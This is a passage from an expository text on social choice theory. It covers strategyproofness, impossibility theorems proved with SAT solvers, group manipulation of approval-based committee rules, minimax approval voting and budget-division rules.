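| Committee | Points if the last voter is honest | Points if the last voter reports {d} |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **8.5** | 7 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | **7.33** |
| a, c, d | 7.5 | 7 |
| b, c, d | 7.5 | 7 |

An honest ballot gets this voter a and b. Dropping both from the ballot gets the voter a, b and d, a gain even under the superset test. The other four voters keep a and b in the committee, while this voter's full point goes to d. Political scientists call this free-riding. Peters notes that other proportional rules, such as Phragmén's, are open to the same strategy.

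### Peters's impossibility theorem

A designer might hope to find some rule that combines the strengths of PAV and of electing the most approved candidates. Peters proved that this is impossible even under very weak versions of both requirements. The theorem concerns rules that always return a single committee, and it uses three conditions:

- *Proportionality.* Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no names in common, as if each voter supported one party. If at least n/k voters approve only c, then c must have a seat.
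- *Strategyproofness against dropping.* No voter can gain under the superset test by leaving liked candidates off the ballot. The rule may be open to any other misreport.
- *Weak efficiency.* If at least k candidates have an approval, nobody without an approval has a seat.

No rule satisfies all three if k is at least 3, n is a multiple of k, and m is at least k + 1. Justified representation implies this form of proportionality, so in these cases any rule that satisfies justified representation must violate at least one of the other two properties.

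The 2018 conference version did not include weak efficiency. Boas Kluiving, Adriaan de Vries and Pepijn Vrijbergen found a gap in one step of the proof, and Peters added the condition in September 2020 to close it.

### Writing the problem in logic

Peters used a computer to find the core of the proof, starting from the smallest case, which has three voters, three seats and four candidates. A ballot must name at least one candidate but not all four, so each voter has 14 possible ballots, and the three voters can fill in their ballots in 14³ = 2,744 ways. For each of these, a rule picks one of four possible committees. That makes 4²⁷⁴⁴ possible rules, too many to check one by one.

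A logical formula can describe all of them at once. For each combination of ballots P and each committee W, it has a variable x(P, W), which is true if the rule elects W when the ballots are P. The formula then imposes these constraints:

1. For every P, exactly one of the variables x(P, W) is true.
2. If W violates proportionality at P, then x(P, W) is not true.
3. If a voter could turn P into P′ by dropping names and would prefer W′ to W, then x(P, W) and x(P′, W′) are not both true.

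For example, let P be the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}. If the rule elected {a, b, d} at P but {a, c, d} when voter 2 reported only {c}, voter 2 would gain by dropping a, since the committee would then contain both a and c instead of only a. The formula therefore excludes this pair of results.

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of the variables that make all such constraints true together. If it finds them, they give a complete table of a rule with the desired properties. Here it proved that no such values exist, so no rule has these properties for these numbers of voters, seats and candidates.

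The solver's record of its reasoning can be too long for people to read. One such record, in another area of mathematics, took up 200 terabytes. Peters therefore used a second kind of program to look for a minimal unsatisfiable set, a group of constraints that contradict one another but would not if we removed any one of them. In voting problems, these sets often involve only a few dozen combinations of ballots, and a person can turn them into an ordinary proof.

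### The proof for three voters

With three voters and three seats, n/k is 1, so a single voter who approves only c can be enough to guarantee c a seat. Proportionality guarantees this only when the ballots look like party votes, but strategyproofness extends it to any case in which nobody else approves c. Suppose each of the other voters approves everyone except c. These are party votes, so c gets a seat, and each of the other voters gets only two of the three candidates they like. Now let these voters switch to their actual ballots one at a time by dropping names. If a switch removed c from the committee, the voter who made it would get all three candidates they like and so would gain, contradicting strategyproofness.

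The proof follows a chain of small changes to the ballots. In row 1, c and d must be on the committee. The third member is a or b, and since we could swap their names, we may assume it is a.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee | Why no other committee is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | c | d | acd | Assumption |
| 2 | ab | ac | d | acd | Voter 2 would drop a |
| 3 | b | ac | d | bcd | With abd, voter 1 in row 2 would drop a |
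| 4 | b | ac | cd | bcd | Voter 3 would drop c |
| 5 | b | a | cd | abd | With abc, voter 2 in row 4 would drop c |
| 6 | b | ad | cd | abd | Voter 2 would drop d |
| 7 | b | ad | c | abc | With bcd, voter 3 in row 6 would drop d |
| 8 | b | ad | ac | abc | Voter 3 would drop a |
| 9 | b | d | ac | bcd | With abd, voter 2 in row 8 would drop a |
| 10 | b | cd | ac | bcd | Voter 2 would drop c |
| 11 | b | cd | a | abd | With abc, voter 3 in row 10 would drop c |
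| 12 | b | cd | ad | abd | Voter 3 would drop d |
| 13 | b | c | ad | abc | With bcd, voter 2 in row 12 would drop d |
| 14 | ab | c | ad | abc | Voter 1 would drop a |

In row 2, voter 2 can drop a to return to row 1, where both a and c have seats, so the committee in row 2 must contain both. In row 3, b and d must have seats, so the committee is abd or bcd. If the rule elected abd, voter 1 in row 2, who likes a and b but gets only a, could drop a and get both. The remaining rows follow by the same two arguments.

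In row 14, voter 3 likes a and d but gets only a. If voter 3 drops a, the ballots are those of row 1, where the committee is acd, which contains both a and d. So voter 3 gains, and no rule can satisfy the conditions.

### From three voters to larger elections

Induction extends the result to larger elections. Suppose a rule with the three properties existed for 12 voters, 4 seats and 7 candidates. We could then use it to build a rule for the smallest case:

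1. Use only ballots that never name two of the candidates. By weak efficiency, these two never win a seat, which leaves a rule for 5 candidates. No other step needs weak efficiency.
2. Let 4 voters vote, and count each of their ballots three times. This gives a rule for 4 voters.
3. Let 3 voters vote on 4 candidates, and add a fourth voter who names only the fifth candidate. That candidate always wins a seat. Removing it leaves a rule for 3 voters, 3 seats and 4 candidates.

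We have just seen that the last rule can't exist, so the first can't either.

Copying ballots works only if the number of voters is a multiple of k. For some small elections where it isn't, the SAT solver found rules with the required properties, but Peters knew no short description of them. Whether the impossibility holds for every sufficiently large n remained open. A designer can't rely on this exception, since turnout is rarely under anyone's control.

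A slightly stronger version of proportionality removes the exception for large electorates. It guarantees c a seat if more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only c, whatever the other ballots are. With three seats, this means more than a quarter of the voters instead of a third. Peters proves that no rule can meet both this version and the other two conditions if k is at least 3 and n is at least k², which for three seats means every electorate of nine or more.

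SAT solvers scale poorly with the number of voters, so such proofs need induction. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) instead uses linear programming to study a related question about committees.

### Committees with two seats

With one seat, approval voting meets Peters's conditions, since proportionality then only means unanimity. With two seats and an odd number of voters, electing the two most approved candidates satisfies justified representation. Because the number of voters is odd, any group of at least half of them is a strict majority. If the group agrees on a candidate, the most approved candidate also has majority support. Any two majorities share a voter, so at least one member of the group approves an elected candidate.

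This argument fails for an even number of voters. If two voters approve {a, b} and two approve {c, d}, an alphabetical tie-break gives both seats to the first pair. Suppose there are two seats, at least four candidates and an even number of voters. Peters proves that no weakly efficient rule can then both represent each half when voters split this way and be strategyproof under the superset test against all misreports. If voters can misreport only by leaving out candidates they approve of, the SAT solver results indicate that suitable rules exist, at least for small elections.

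Duddy's *Electing a representative committee by approval ballot* (2014) contains an earlier impossibility result. Duddy's theorem concerns rules that may choose the committee by lottery, but Peters restates it for rules without chance, with three candidates x, y and z and two seats. No rule meets these conditions for every way of assigning the three names:

- For some number t, if t voters approve only x and t + 1 approve y and z, the committee is not {y, z}.
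- If everyone who approves x also approves y, and somebody approves y but not x, then x doesn't win a seat without y.
- A voter who likes x and y can't get both by dropping y if the honest ballot doesn't already elect both.

The first condition protects a minority slightly smaller than half. Electing the two most approved candidates violates it, because the larger group always takes both seats.

### Rules that allow ties

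Peters's theorem requires a rule to return a single committee, but most committee rules sometimes produce ties. Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues asked in *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving* whether returning all tied committees would avoid the impossibility. They used Kelly's cautious test from the previous section to judge gains, and assumed that voters compare individual committees by how many members they like.

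The impossibility remains for the same values of k, n and m if we replace weak efficiency with Pareto-efficiency. The formula for the smallest case has close to 11 million constraints, and a laptop needed about 20 minutes to write them but less than 10 seconds to find that they contradict one another. The readable proof needs only three combinations of ballots:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Possible committees |
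|---|---|---|---|
| cd | a | bcd | acd |
| cd | acd | b | bcd |
| cd | acd | bcd | acd, bcd or both |

Pareto-efficiency requires c and d to win seats in all three rows. Proportionality, extended as before, requires a to win a seat in the first row and b to win one in the second. In the third row, voter 2 could drop c and d to get the first row's result, which elects all three candidates they like. The rule therefore can't return bcd in the third row, even as part of a tie. Voter 3 could similarly drop c and d, which excludes acd and leaves no committee for the rule to return.

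Kluiving and colleagues did most of the proof by computer, so they could easily try other assumptions. Their results for three voters, three seats and four candidates show how much the impossibility depends on the exact assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Does a suitable rule exist? |
|---|---|
| Voters only drop names | No |
| Voters only add names | Yes, PAV |
| Voters expect ties to end in the best way for them | Yes |
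| Voters expect ties to end in the worst way for them | Yes |
| The rule must resist both kinds of voter | No |
| Weak efficiency replaces Pareto-efficiency | Yes |
| Voters compare committees by the superset test | Yes |

The rule they found for weak efficiency is unattractive. It looks for the largest group of voters whose ballots together name no more candidates than the group has members, and returns every committee that contains all of those candidates. For the ballots in the third row above, no such group exists, so all four committees tie, including abc, even though acd is at least as good for every voter and better for two. Allowing ties thus creates some possibilities in theory, but Kluiving and colleagues found no general rule that a designer could use.

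### Elections in which parties win seats

In *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) studied elections in which voters approve parties and one party can win several seats. There was reason to expect a better result here, because proportionality and strategyproofness are compatible if each voter can name only one party, and also if the outcome is a lottery over parties instead of an allocation of whole seats.

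Two impossibility theorems apply to anonymous rules that are strategyproof under the count test, where a voter counts the seats of all the parties they approve. Both theorems assume at least three seats and a number of voters divisible by 2k.

| Representation condition | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| A party that at least n/k voters approve alone gets at least one seat | At least k + 1 |
| A party that at least ℓ · n/k voters approve alone gets at least ℓ seats | At least 4 |

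The first theorem needs more parties than seats because a rule could otherwise give every party a seat regardless of the ballots. The second theorem also covers a parliament with many more seats than parties.

If the number of seats is a multiple of the number of voters, letting each voter fill an equal share of the seats avoids both theorems. For example, three voters filling six seats would each fill two. This isn't practical for a parliament, since the rule needs at least as many seats as voters.

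Delemazure and colleagues also used a SAT solver for the smallest case, which has six voters, three seats and four parties. The shortest proof they could extract involves 635 combinations of ballots and more than 20,000 constraints, too many for a person to check, so they verified the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic rules of logic. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2025) give the formal version.

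### Protecting voters without a representative

A designer could settle for a weaker guarantee that covers only voters with no approved party on the committee, so that they cannot gain by lying. Delemazure and colleagues argue that these voters have the strongest reason to manipulate, since they have no representation to lose. The Chamberlin-Courant rule is the only Thiele rule that satisfies both this guarantee and the one-seat condition in the table above. The result also holds for committees of individual candidates.

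To see why, suppose a voter has no representative on the winning committee W. This voter adds nothing to W's score, so a lie can't lower it. Let V be a committee that would represent the voter. The honest ballot already counts towards V, and no voter can count more than once, so a lie can't raise V's score either. So if W was ahead of V before the lie, it stays ahead.

Under PAV, a voter can raise V's score by lying, because a second approved member adds half a point. In one case of the general construction, ten voters fill two seats. One voter approves {c, d}, another approves {a}, and the other eight are split evenly among {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}.

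| Committee | Points if the second voter reports {a} | Points if the second voter reports {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| c, d | **9.5** | 9.5 |
| a, b | 9 | **9.5, wins the alphabetical tie-break** |
| a, c or a, d | 9 | 9 |
| b, c or b, d | 8 | 9 |

The second voter falsely adds b to the ballot, which gets a into the committee. This example shows that adding names can help under PAV, although Peters writes that it never does. A designer who uses PAV therefore has to look for ballots with added names as well as ballots with omitted ones.

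Under the Chamberlin-Courant rule, voters who are already represented can still gain by misreporting. Suppose five voters fill two seats. Three approve only a, one approves only c, and the last approves a and b. If the last voter reports honestly, a and c win because together they represent everyone. If this voter drops a, then {a, b} and {a, c} each represent four voters, and {a, b} wins the tie-break, so the voter gets two approved winners instead of one. The rule also ignores the size of groups, as shown by the earlier example in which a majority got one seat out of five. It is better suited to a panel that should include many viewpoints than to a parliament.

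### How much a manipulator needs to know

In all these theorems, a lie counts as a problem if it would help against some combination of other ballots, but a voter who doesn't know the other ballots may not risk it. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) proposes measuring how many other people's reports a participant must know before a lie is safe. A safe lie never makes the participant worse off, whatever the unknown reports are, and sometimes makes them better off.

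Sinay and Gonen apply this measure to dropping names from a ballot under PAV, and judge gains by the superset test. In an example with six voters, two seats, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, one voter likes a and b and is deciding whether to drop a.

If the voter knows only one other ballot, {a}, dropping a from their own ballot is risky. The remaining ballots could be three copies of {b, c} and one of {b}. An honest vote then produces a tie between {a, b} and {b, c}, which {a, b} wins. If the voter drops a, then a loses its seat to c.

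If the voter knows that two other ballots name only a, dropping a is safe, because a will be elected whatever the remaining three ballots are. If those three are {a}, {a} and {c}, the lie helps the voter by changing the committee from {a, c} to {a, b}.

In general, Sinay and Gonen prove that no drop is safe for a voter who knows fewer than ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ other ballots, where the brackets mean rounding down. A drop can be safe once the voter knows n/k ballots, rounded up. This happens if all of those ballots name only the candidate the voter wants to drop, because PAV then guarantees that candidate a seat. Both numbers shrink as the committee grows. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, knowing 100 such ballots is enough, and a member of a union branch or a local party might know that many.

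To make manipulation harder, Sinay and Gonen propose a family of Thiele rules in which a voter's j-th approved member is worth d/(j + d − 1) points. Setting d to 1 gives PAV, and larger values bring the rule closer to electing the candidates with the most approvals. The rule guarantees a representative only to groups of at least dn/k voters with a common candidate, but dropping an approved candidate is never safe for a voter who knows at most ⌊dn/(k + 2d − 1)⌋ − 1 other ballots. For 1,000 voters and ten seats, the guarantees are as follows.

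| d | Points for the first three approved members | Group size that guarantees a representative | Known ballots with which no drop is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, ½, ⅓ | 100 | Up to 89 |
| 2 | 1, ⅔, ½ | 200 | Up to 152 |
| 5 | 1, 5/6, 5/7 | 500 | Up to 262 |
| 10 | 1, 10/11, 5/6 | 1,000 | Up to 343 |

Raising d makes manipulation harder but greatly weakens the guarantee for minorities. Moving from d = 1 to d = 2 doubles the size a minority needs for a guaranteed seat, but increases the number of ballots a manipulator must know by only about 70 percent. At d = 10, the guarantee applies only to unanimous electorates. Sinay and Gonen don't know whether another rule could offer a better tradeoff. They conjecture that no reasonable rule, apart from electing the most approved candidates, can protect against voters who know more than about half the ballots. Their guarantees against manipulation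 also cover only voters who leave off candidates they approve of, not voters who add candidates they don't.

Simulations also suggest that how voters behave depends on what they know about each other's preferences. Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, used trial and error to train programs to vote in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The simulated voters ranked the candidates, so they had more than two levels of preference. When they knew everyone's preferences and a lie could help them, they learned to lie, often by withholding approval from their favourite. When they knew only how likely different preferences were, they approved a certain number of their top-ranked candidates.

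These ballots were sincere, but they often approved too few candidates for the good of the group. Requiring each voter to approve a number of candidates equal to at least 40 percent of the number of seats, rounded down, raised total welfare in about half of 576 experiments and lowered it in 3 percent. But voters with dichotomous preferences who like fewer candidates than the minimum would have to approve some they dislike, so the minimum is useful only if most voters have several levels of preference.

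## Protecting a rule against groups of voters

The guarantees so far concern one voter acting alone, but colleagues, friends or members of a party can agree in advance how to vote. Approval voting for a single winner protects against groups in which every member wants to gain. But with three or more alternatives and more than a handful of voters, no unanimous rule also protects against groups in which some members gain and the rest are no worse off.

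### Weak and strong group-strategyproofness

A rule is *weakly group-strategyproof* if no group can misreport so that all its members gain. It is *strongly group-strategyproof* if no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. The strong version excludes more misreports, so it implies the weak one. Both imply ordinary strategyproofness, because a group can consist of one voter.

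The two versions are equivalent when nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) point out in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*. Any change of outcome then makes each voter better or worse off, so a group member who isn't worse off must be better off. Voters with dichotomous preferences, however, are often indifferent. For example, a voter who likes three of ten candidates is indifferent between the two candidates in 24 of the 45 possible pairs. In each of these cases, the voter could help someone else without being worse off.

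### Approval voting against groups

To prove that approval voting is weakly group-strategyproof, suppose a group misreports and all its members gain. Since they have only two levels of preference, they must all dislike the old winner, y, and like the new winner, x. Their honest ballots therefore all include x and leave out y, so misreporting can only take votes from x or add votes to y. Since y was already ahead of x, it stays ahead, and x can't win.

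*The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* proves this for the version where some voters have more weight than others. For voters with dichotomous preferences, the same argument covers the single-winner quota rule and the weighted approval voting described earlier. Under both rules, removing an alternative from a ballot never raises that alternative's score, and adding one never lowers its score.

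Three voters are enough to show that approval voting fails the strong version. Ties go to a.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes for a | Votes for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | {a, b} | {b} | {a} | 2 | 2 | a |
| Voter 1 drops a | {b} | {b} | {a} | 1 | 2 | b |

Voter 1 likes both alternatives and loses nothing, while voter 2 gains. Voter 3 loses but isn't part of the group.

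The failure can also occur without a tie. In a five-voter example from the same study, one voter likes only a, two like both a and b, and two like only b. If everyone votes honestly, b wins by four votes to three. If the two voters who like both leave b off their ballots, a wins by three votes to two. In general, voters who like both front-runners can overturn any lead smaller than their number.

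### Where even the weak version fails

Barberà, Berga and Moreno report that with two or three possible outcomes, every strategyproof rule is also weakly group-strategyproof. With more outcomes, whether this holds depends on the domain. They compare several domains in a later survey, *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (2017).

The median rule for alternatives on a line is weakly group-strategyproof. Suppose a group wants to move the winner to the right. Every member's favourite must lie to the right of the current winner, since anyone else would dislike the move. But these voters already vote for alternatives to the right of the winner, so changing their ballots cannot move the median further right.

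The quota rules for admitting members to a club are strategyproof but not weakly group-strategyproof. With three or more candidates, as shown earlier, honest ballots can elect a set that every voter likes less than some other set. If all the voters report that other set, it wins and everyone gains.

Electing the k most approved candidates to a committee has the same weakness, as Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis observe in *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*. Suppose there are two seats, ties are broken alphabetically, and the ballots are {c}, {d} and {a, b}. Each candidate has one vote, so a and b win. If the first two voters both report {c, d}, c and d win with two votes each, and each of these voters gets a member they like. Such a trade can't work with only one winner, because everyone in the group would have to like that winner and would already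 be voting for it.

### The impossibility theorem

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a rule for electing k of m candidates can't be both unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof if k is between 1 and m − 2 and there are at least 3(m − k) voters. The first version of their paper, from 2024, stated the theorem without the condition on the number of voters. In an election with three candidates and a single winner (k = 1), the theorem applies if there are at least six voters.

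Unanimity here requires only that a committee win if every voter approves exactly its members. Voters again compare committees by how many members they like.

The proof first shows that such a rule would have to be Pareto-efficient. Suppose the rule elects a committee W, although another committee V is at least as good for every voter and better for one. If all voters report exactly the members of V, unanimity requires V to win. One voter then gains and nobody loses, which violates strong group-strategyproofness.

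The next step turns an election with rankings into one with approval ballots by replacing each ranking with a group of voters. The first voter in the group approves only the top alternative, the second approves the top two, and so on, until the last voter approves all but the lowest-ranked alternative. Every voter also approves k − 1 dummy candidates, which fill all the seats but one.

In the paper's example, two voters rank three alternatives and the committee has two seats, so there is one dummy, d.

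| Ranking | Ballot of the first copy | Ballot of the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | {x, d} | {x, y, d} |
| y, z, x | {y, d} | {y, z, d} |

A Pareto-efficient rule must elect d. Otherwise two of x, y and z would have seats, and the voter with the ballot {x, d} would dislike at least one of them. Replacing that one with d would help this voter and hurt nobody, since everyone likes d. The committee therefore consists of d and one of x, y and z, and we can treat this second member as the winner of the election with rankings. The winner can't be z, because {y, d} is at least as good as {z, d} for all four voters and better for two. This fits the rankings, which both place y above z.

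The resulting rule for rankings must be strategyproof. Suppose the first ranking voter could get a better winner by reporting a different ranking. In the approval election, the two copies would then change their ballots together, with these effects:

| Winner changes from | Copy with {x, d} | Copy with {x, y, d} |
|---|---|---|
| y to x | Gains | Indifferent |
| z to y | Indifferent | Gains |
| z to x | Gains | Gains |

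In every row, at least one copy gains and neither loses, so a strongly group-strategyproof rule can't allow any of these changes. A weakly group-strategyproof rule could allow the first two, so the proof doesn't extend to weak group-strategyproofness.

Every alternative can win under the rule for rankings, since an efficient rule must elect an alternative that everyone ranks first. With at least three ranked alternatives, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that one ranking voter is a dictator. The construction has m − k + 1 ranked alternatives, so the argument requires k to be at most m − 2.

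The last step is to show that the dictatorship leads to a contradiction. Suppose there are three ranking voters and the first is the dictator. With three alternatives and a single winner, there are no dummies, and the six approval voters have the ballots below. The ballots in the first two columns come from rankings that put x and y above z.

| Voter | Dictator ranks x first | Dictator ranks y first | Third case |
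|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first copy | {x} | {y} | {x, y} |
| 1, second copy | {x, y} | {x, y} | {x, y} |
| 2, first copy | {x} | {x} | {x} |
| 2, second copy | {x, y} | {x, y} | {x, y} |
| 3, first copy | {y} | {y} | {y} |
| 3, second copy | {x, y} | {x, y} | {x, y} |
| **Winner** | x | y | ? |

The third case doesn't come from any rankings, but the rule must still return a winner. If the winner isn't x, the dictator's first copy can report {x}, which produces the first column, where x wins. Voter 2's first copy gains, and the dictator's first copy loses nothing because it likes x. If the winner is x, the dictator's first copy can report {y}, which helps voter 3's first copy in the same way. So some group can manipulate the rule whichever alternative wins.

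With two voters, a serial dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof. The case of three to five voters is still open, and so is the case in which all but one of three or more candidates get a seat.

### Why a dictator doesn't help

When voters have strict preferences over the alternatives, groups can't manipulate a dictatorship, because only the dictator can change the winner and the dictator already gets their favourite. With approval ballots, a dictator may find several outcomes equally good, so the rule must also specify how to choose among them.

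Suppose the committee has two seats and the rule fills them from the dictator's ballot. If the dictator approves fewer than two candidates, the rule adds others in alphabetical order, and if they approve more than two, it keeps the alphabetically first two. A dictator who likes a, b and c gets a and b. If they report {a, c} instead, they get a and c, which is just as good for them and better for a voter who likes only c. The rule is still weakly group-strategyproof, because the dictator can never gain by misreporting.

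In a serial dictatorship, the other voters choose in turn among the dictator's best outcomes. This rule is Pareto-efficient and weakly group-strategyproof, but it fails strong group-strategyproofness with three or more voters. Suppose there is one winner, voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes b, and voter 3 likes a. Voter 1 leaves the choice to voter 2, who picks b. If voter 1 drops b from the ballot, a wins, so voter 3 gains and voter 1 is no worse off.

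### Minimax approval voting

Electing the most approved candidates can leave some voters very dissatisfied. Brams, Kilgour and Sanver proposed minimax approval voting to avoid this. It elects the committee whose largest Hamming distance from any ballot is smallest. Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis give an example with two seats.

| Ballot | Distance from {a, b} | Distance from {a, c} |
|---|---|---|
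| {a, b, e} | 1 | 3 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 2 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 2 | 2 |
| {c, d, e} | 5 | 3 |
| **Largest** | 5 | 3 |

The two most approved candidates are a and b, but the last voter disagrees with the committee {a, b} about all five candidates. The committee {a, c} is a minimax winner because its largest distance from any ballot is 3, and no committee has a smaller one.

Because the least satisfied voter determines the result, voters can gain by exaggerating. *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*, by LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, gives an example with the ballots {c, d}, {d, e}, {c, d, e}, {e}, {a, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e}. With two seats, {d, e} and {c, e} tie, so the first voter gets only one candidate they like. If this voter also approves a and b, which have little other support, both committees are at distance 4 from the new ballot. The committee {c, d}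 then wins with a largest distance of 3, and the voter gets both candidates they like.

Finding a minimax committee is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large election. Researchers have therefore looked for truthful rules that approximate minimax. A rule does this within a factor r if its largest distance is never more than r times the smallest possible.

The dictator's rule from above, for instance, approximates minimax within a factor of 3. Let D be the largest distance from the minimax committee to any voter's ballot. The dictator's committee is at least as close to the dictator's ballot as the minimax committee is, so it is at most D from that ballot. The dictator's ballot is at most D from the minimax committee, which is at most D from every voter's ballot. The dictator's committee is therefore at most 3D from every voter's ballot.

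Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis improve the factor to 3 − 2/(k + 1) for every Pareto-efficient rule, including the serial dictatorship and the rule that elects the k most approved candidates. They also show that no strategyproof rule has a factor below 2 − 2/(k + 1). For two seats, the best possible factor for a strategyproof rule therefore lies between 4/3 and 7/3.

Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether a strongly group-strategyproof rule could achieve any finite factor. The impossibility theorem rules this out for the numbers of voters and seats that it covers. In those cases, a strongly group-strategyproof rule can't be unanimous, so it sometimes elects a different committee when all voters approve the same k candidates. The smallest possible distance is then zero, and the rule's distance is positive, so it isn't within any finite factor of the optimum. The error could still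 be small, and Caragiannis and colleagues note that such a rule might keep the distance within a fixed amount of the optimum.

### Facilities and classifiers

The same theorem applies to placing a facility in a network when agents report their locations and the facility can go only at certain nodes. With three candidates, each approval ballot corresponds to a corner of a cube, where each coordinate is 1 if the voter approves that candidate and 0 otherwise. The distance between two corners along the edges is their Hamming distance. If the facility can go only at the three corners with a single 1, choosing its site is the same as electing one candidate. So any strongly group-strategyproof mechanism sometimes puts the facility elsewhere even when all the agents are at the same permitted corner.

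The restriction on sites is essential. If every corner is permitted, a dictator's only best site is their own location, so they can't help another voter without making themselves worse off.

In the classification problem, several agents label a set of data points as positive or negative, and the mechanism must label exactly k points as positive. For example, a bank may have money for k loans and advisers who disagree about which applicants are good risks. The points correspond to candidates and the positive labels to approvals. A strongly group-strategyproof mechanism must therefore sometimes return labels that differ from the agents' unanimous labels, even when those include exactly k positives. Choosing at random among such mechanisms doesn't avoid this. A dictatorship does if every agent always labels exactly k points as positive, again because the dictator has only one best outcome.

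### When to demand the strong version

The strong version is worth considering when voters care about one another or owe one another favours, and know enough about the other ballots to help safely. A small committee that votes openly may meet these conditions. In a large secret election, helping is risky. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b but approves only b to help it win, and the other ballots are {a}, {c} and {c}. If ties go to the alphabetically first alternative, the honest ballot {a, b} would have elected a, but the ballot {b} elects c.

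Neither version covers bribery. If b's supporters pay voter 1 enough, voter 1 may help them even if it leads to a result voter 1 likes less. Secret ballots protect better against this, because b's supporters can't check how voter 1 voted.

With only two alternatives, strongly group-strategyproof rules do exist. In *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, Manjunath (2012) shows that with more than two voters, these rules are the constant rules and the "consensus rules". One consensus rule elects b if somebody prefers b and nobody prefers a, and otherwise elects a. A group can change the winner from a to b only if everyone who prefers a joins it, and they would all be worse off. This rule may suit an organisation that changes its statutes only if no member objects, but it allows one voter to overrule all the others.

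The study of obnoxious facilities gives another measure of what is lost by protecting a rule against groups. In its model, agents live at known places along a road and report which facilities they want to be far from. A weakly group-strategyproof mechanism can maximise their total welfare for up to three facilities. Under strong group-strategyproofness, no mechanism can guarantee more than 60 percent of the maximum even for one facility, and the choice of site must essentially ignore the agents' reports.

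A designer who can't rule out every group manipulation can ask how large a group must be to recognise one without knowing the other votes. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) study this in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, for voters with strict rankings and groups in which every member must gain. Suppose five voters use plurality, and three of them have a, b and d as their respective favourites but all rank c last. If these three vote honestly, c may win with the other two votes, but if they all vote for b, c is certain to lose. Under plurality with at least three alternatives, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation contains half the voters, rounded up.

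## Dividing a budget or choosing by lottery

If 51 voters like only a and 49 like only b, approval voting elects a, and the 49 get nothing. A group can avoid this by splitting a budget between projects or by choosing the winner by lottery. Strategyproof committee rules cannot guarantee seats to large minorities. With either a split budget or a lottery, a strategyproof rule can give every voter a fair share, but the result is sometimes inefficient.

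### One model for lotteries, money and time

A distribution gives each alternative a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. A share can be a chance of winning, part of a budget or part of a timetable. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) treat all three as the same problem. Their examples include a club that spreads its weekly meetings over several days and a television station that divides its airtime among languages.

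A voter's utility is the total share of the alternatives they like. If voter i likes the set Aᵢ, the utility of a distribution p is

uᵢ(p) = the sum of p(x) over all x in Aᵢ.

For a lottery, this is the chance that a liked alternative wins, which is all that matters to a voter with dichotomous preferences. For a budget, the formula also assumes that a euro for one liked project is worth as much to the voter as a euro for another, however much each already has. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede that this is less natural for funding a library, since a tenth of a library may be of no use.

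Strategyproofness and efficiency mean the same as before, except that voters now compare distributions by their utility.

### Random dictatorship

When voters have strict rankings, lotteries offer only a limited way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A lottery rule is strategyproof here if no voter can increase their expected value by lying, for any values consistent with their ranking. A random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a voter drawn with fixed probabilities, is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if its owner is drawn. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that are certain to elect an alternative if everyone ranks it first.

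Random dictatorship can't find compromises. Suppose voter 1 values a at 10, c at 9 and b at 0, while voter 2 values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0. If each voter has an equal chance of being the dictator, both expect a value of 5. Both would prefer c, but c can't win because nobody ranks it first.

With approval ballots and two levels of preference, the dictator may like several alternatives equally, so the rule can choose the one that suits the other voters best. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an Amazon programme that gave 0.5 percent of a purchase price to a charity of the customer's choice. If one customer could approve charities a and b, and another b and c, Amazon could send both donations to b. More money would then go to a charity that both customers like.

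### Five rules on one set of ballots

Five voters report {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {a}, in that order. Here are five ways to divide a budget among the four projects:

- The *utilitarian rule* maximises the sum of the utilities. It gives everything to the project with the most approvals and divides the money equally if several projects tie.
- The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. Each part goes to whichever of that voter's liked projects has the most approvals overall, again with equal division in a tie. Duddy introduced this rule in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (2015).
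- *Random priority* takes the average of the serial dictatorships for all possible orders of the voters.
- The *egalitarian rule* makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.
- The *Nash product rule* maximises the product of the utilities.

The table shows the resulting shares and utilities in percent.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Voters 1 and 2 | Voters 3 and 4 | Voter 5 |
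|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
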